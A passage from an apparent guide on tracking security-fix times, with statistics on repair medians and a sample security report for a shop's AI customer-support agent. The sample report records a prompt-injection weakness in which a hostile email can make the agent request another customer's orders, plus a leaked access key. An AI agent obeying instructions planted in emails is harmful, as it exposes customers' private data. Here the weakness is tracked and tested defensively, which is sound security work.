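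Repair times also depend heavily on the kind of weakness. In Verizon's analysis of suppliers' cloud accounts, organisations resolved half the findings about missing or badly configured multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) within a month, but took almost eight months to resolve half of those about weak passwords and badly set permissions. A single median repair time for the shop's whole tracker could therefore improve just because that month's findings were easier to fix. Once it has enough findings, the shop should report code flaws and behavioural weaknesses separately.

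Deadlines should reflect what teams can achieve. runZero's *Beyond Bugs* (2026) quotes Verizon's full report as finding that organisations at their best fix 30% to 40% of instances of known-exploited vulnerabilities in the first week after detection. The shop has far fewer systems, so it can reasonably aim higher for a serious flaw in its own code.

Cyentia also uses a *half-life*, the time a team takes to resolve half its findings. For high-risk findings, the best teams had a half-life of 10 days, and the slowest tenth had a half-life of 249 days. The report links faster repair to continuous testing, a conclusion that again suits Cobalt's interests. But companies that can afford continuous testing may simply have more programmers to make repairs.

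Its survey of 450 security leaders and practitioners found that 57% of senior executives believed their organisation consistently met its repair deadlines, but only 15% of practitioners agreed. One way to avoid this gap at the shop is to give the owner and the programmers the same page to read.

### A sample report

Six of the twelve findings in the report below are verified closed, after 9, 12, 25, 30, 46 and 60 days. These six took 30 days on average, but the Kaplan–Meier median time to closure, which also accounts for the other six, is 60 days.

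**Support agent security report, 30 September**

Two serious weaknesses remain. A hostile email can sometimes make the model request another customer's orders, although the order tool blocks the request. One server wrote an access key to its logs again because it was running an old version of the agent. The shop replaced the key on 20 September and found no sign that anyone had used it.

Programmers closed one finding in September, but another reopened and a dependency check found a new one. The share closed therefore fell.

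| Measure | 31 August | 30 September |
|---|---|---|
| Verified closed | 6 of 11 (55%) | 6 of 12 (50%) |
| Median time to verified closure, including open findings | 46 days | 60 days |
| Reopened after verification | 0 of 6 | 1 of 7 |
| Inconclusive | 0 of 11 | 1 of 12 |
| Required tests completed | 40 of 40 | 38 of 40 |

| Unresolved finding | Severity | Age | State | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
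| B: email makes the agent forward private data | Serious | 80 days | Fix awaiting verification; 3 of 100 attacks worked in the last test | Test the new mail filter with 700 attempts by 9 October |
| D: access key in the logs | Serious | 95 days | Reopened | Update the server and test every copy by 2 October |
| G: package with a published flaw | Moderate | 20 days | Open | Install the fixed version by 5 October |
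| H: courier's tool accepts customers' addresses | Moderate | 40 days | Inconclusive; the courier's test server was offline | Repeat both missed tests by 7 October |
| J: error messages reveal folder names | Minor | 100 days | Open | Remove the names in the next release |
| K: agent reveals which model it uses | Minor | 70 days | Risk accepted until 31 December | Owner reviews the decision in December |

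Warnings from the static scanner fell from 20 to 12 after it was updated. Changes to the agent account for only one or two of the eight warnings that disappeared. The scanner's new version no longer detects finding J, so a programmer has written a separate test for it.

The owner needs to decide by 2 October whether a person should approve every reply that contains order details until finding B passes its test. This would delay about 40 replies a day.
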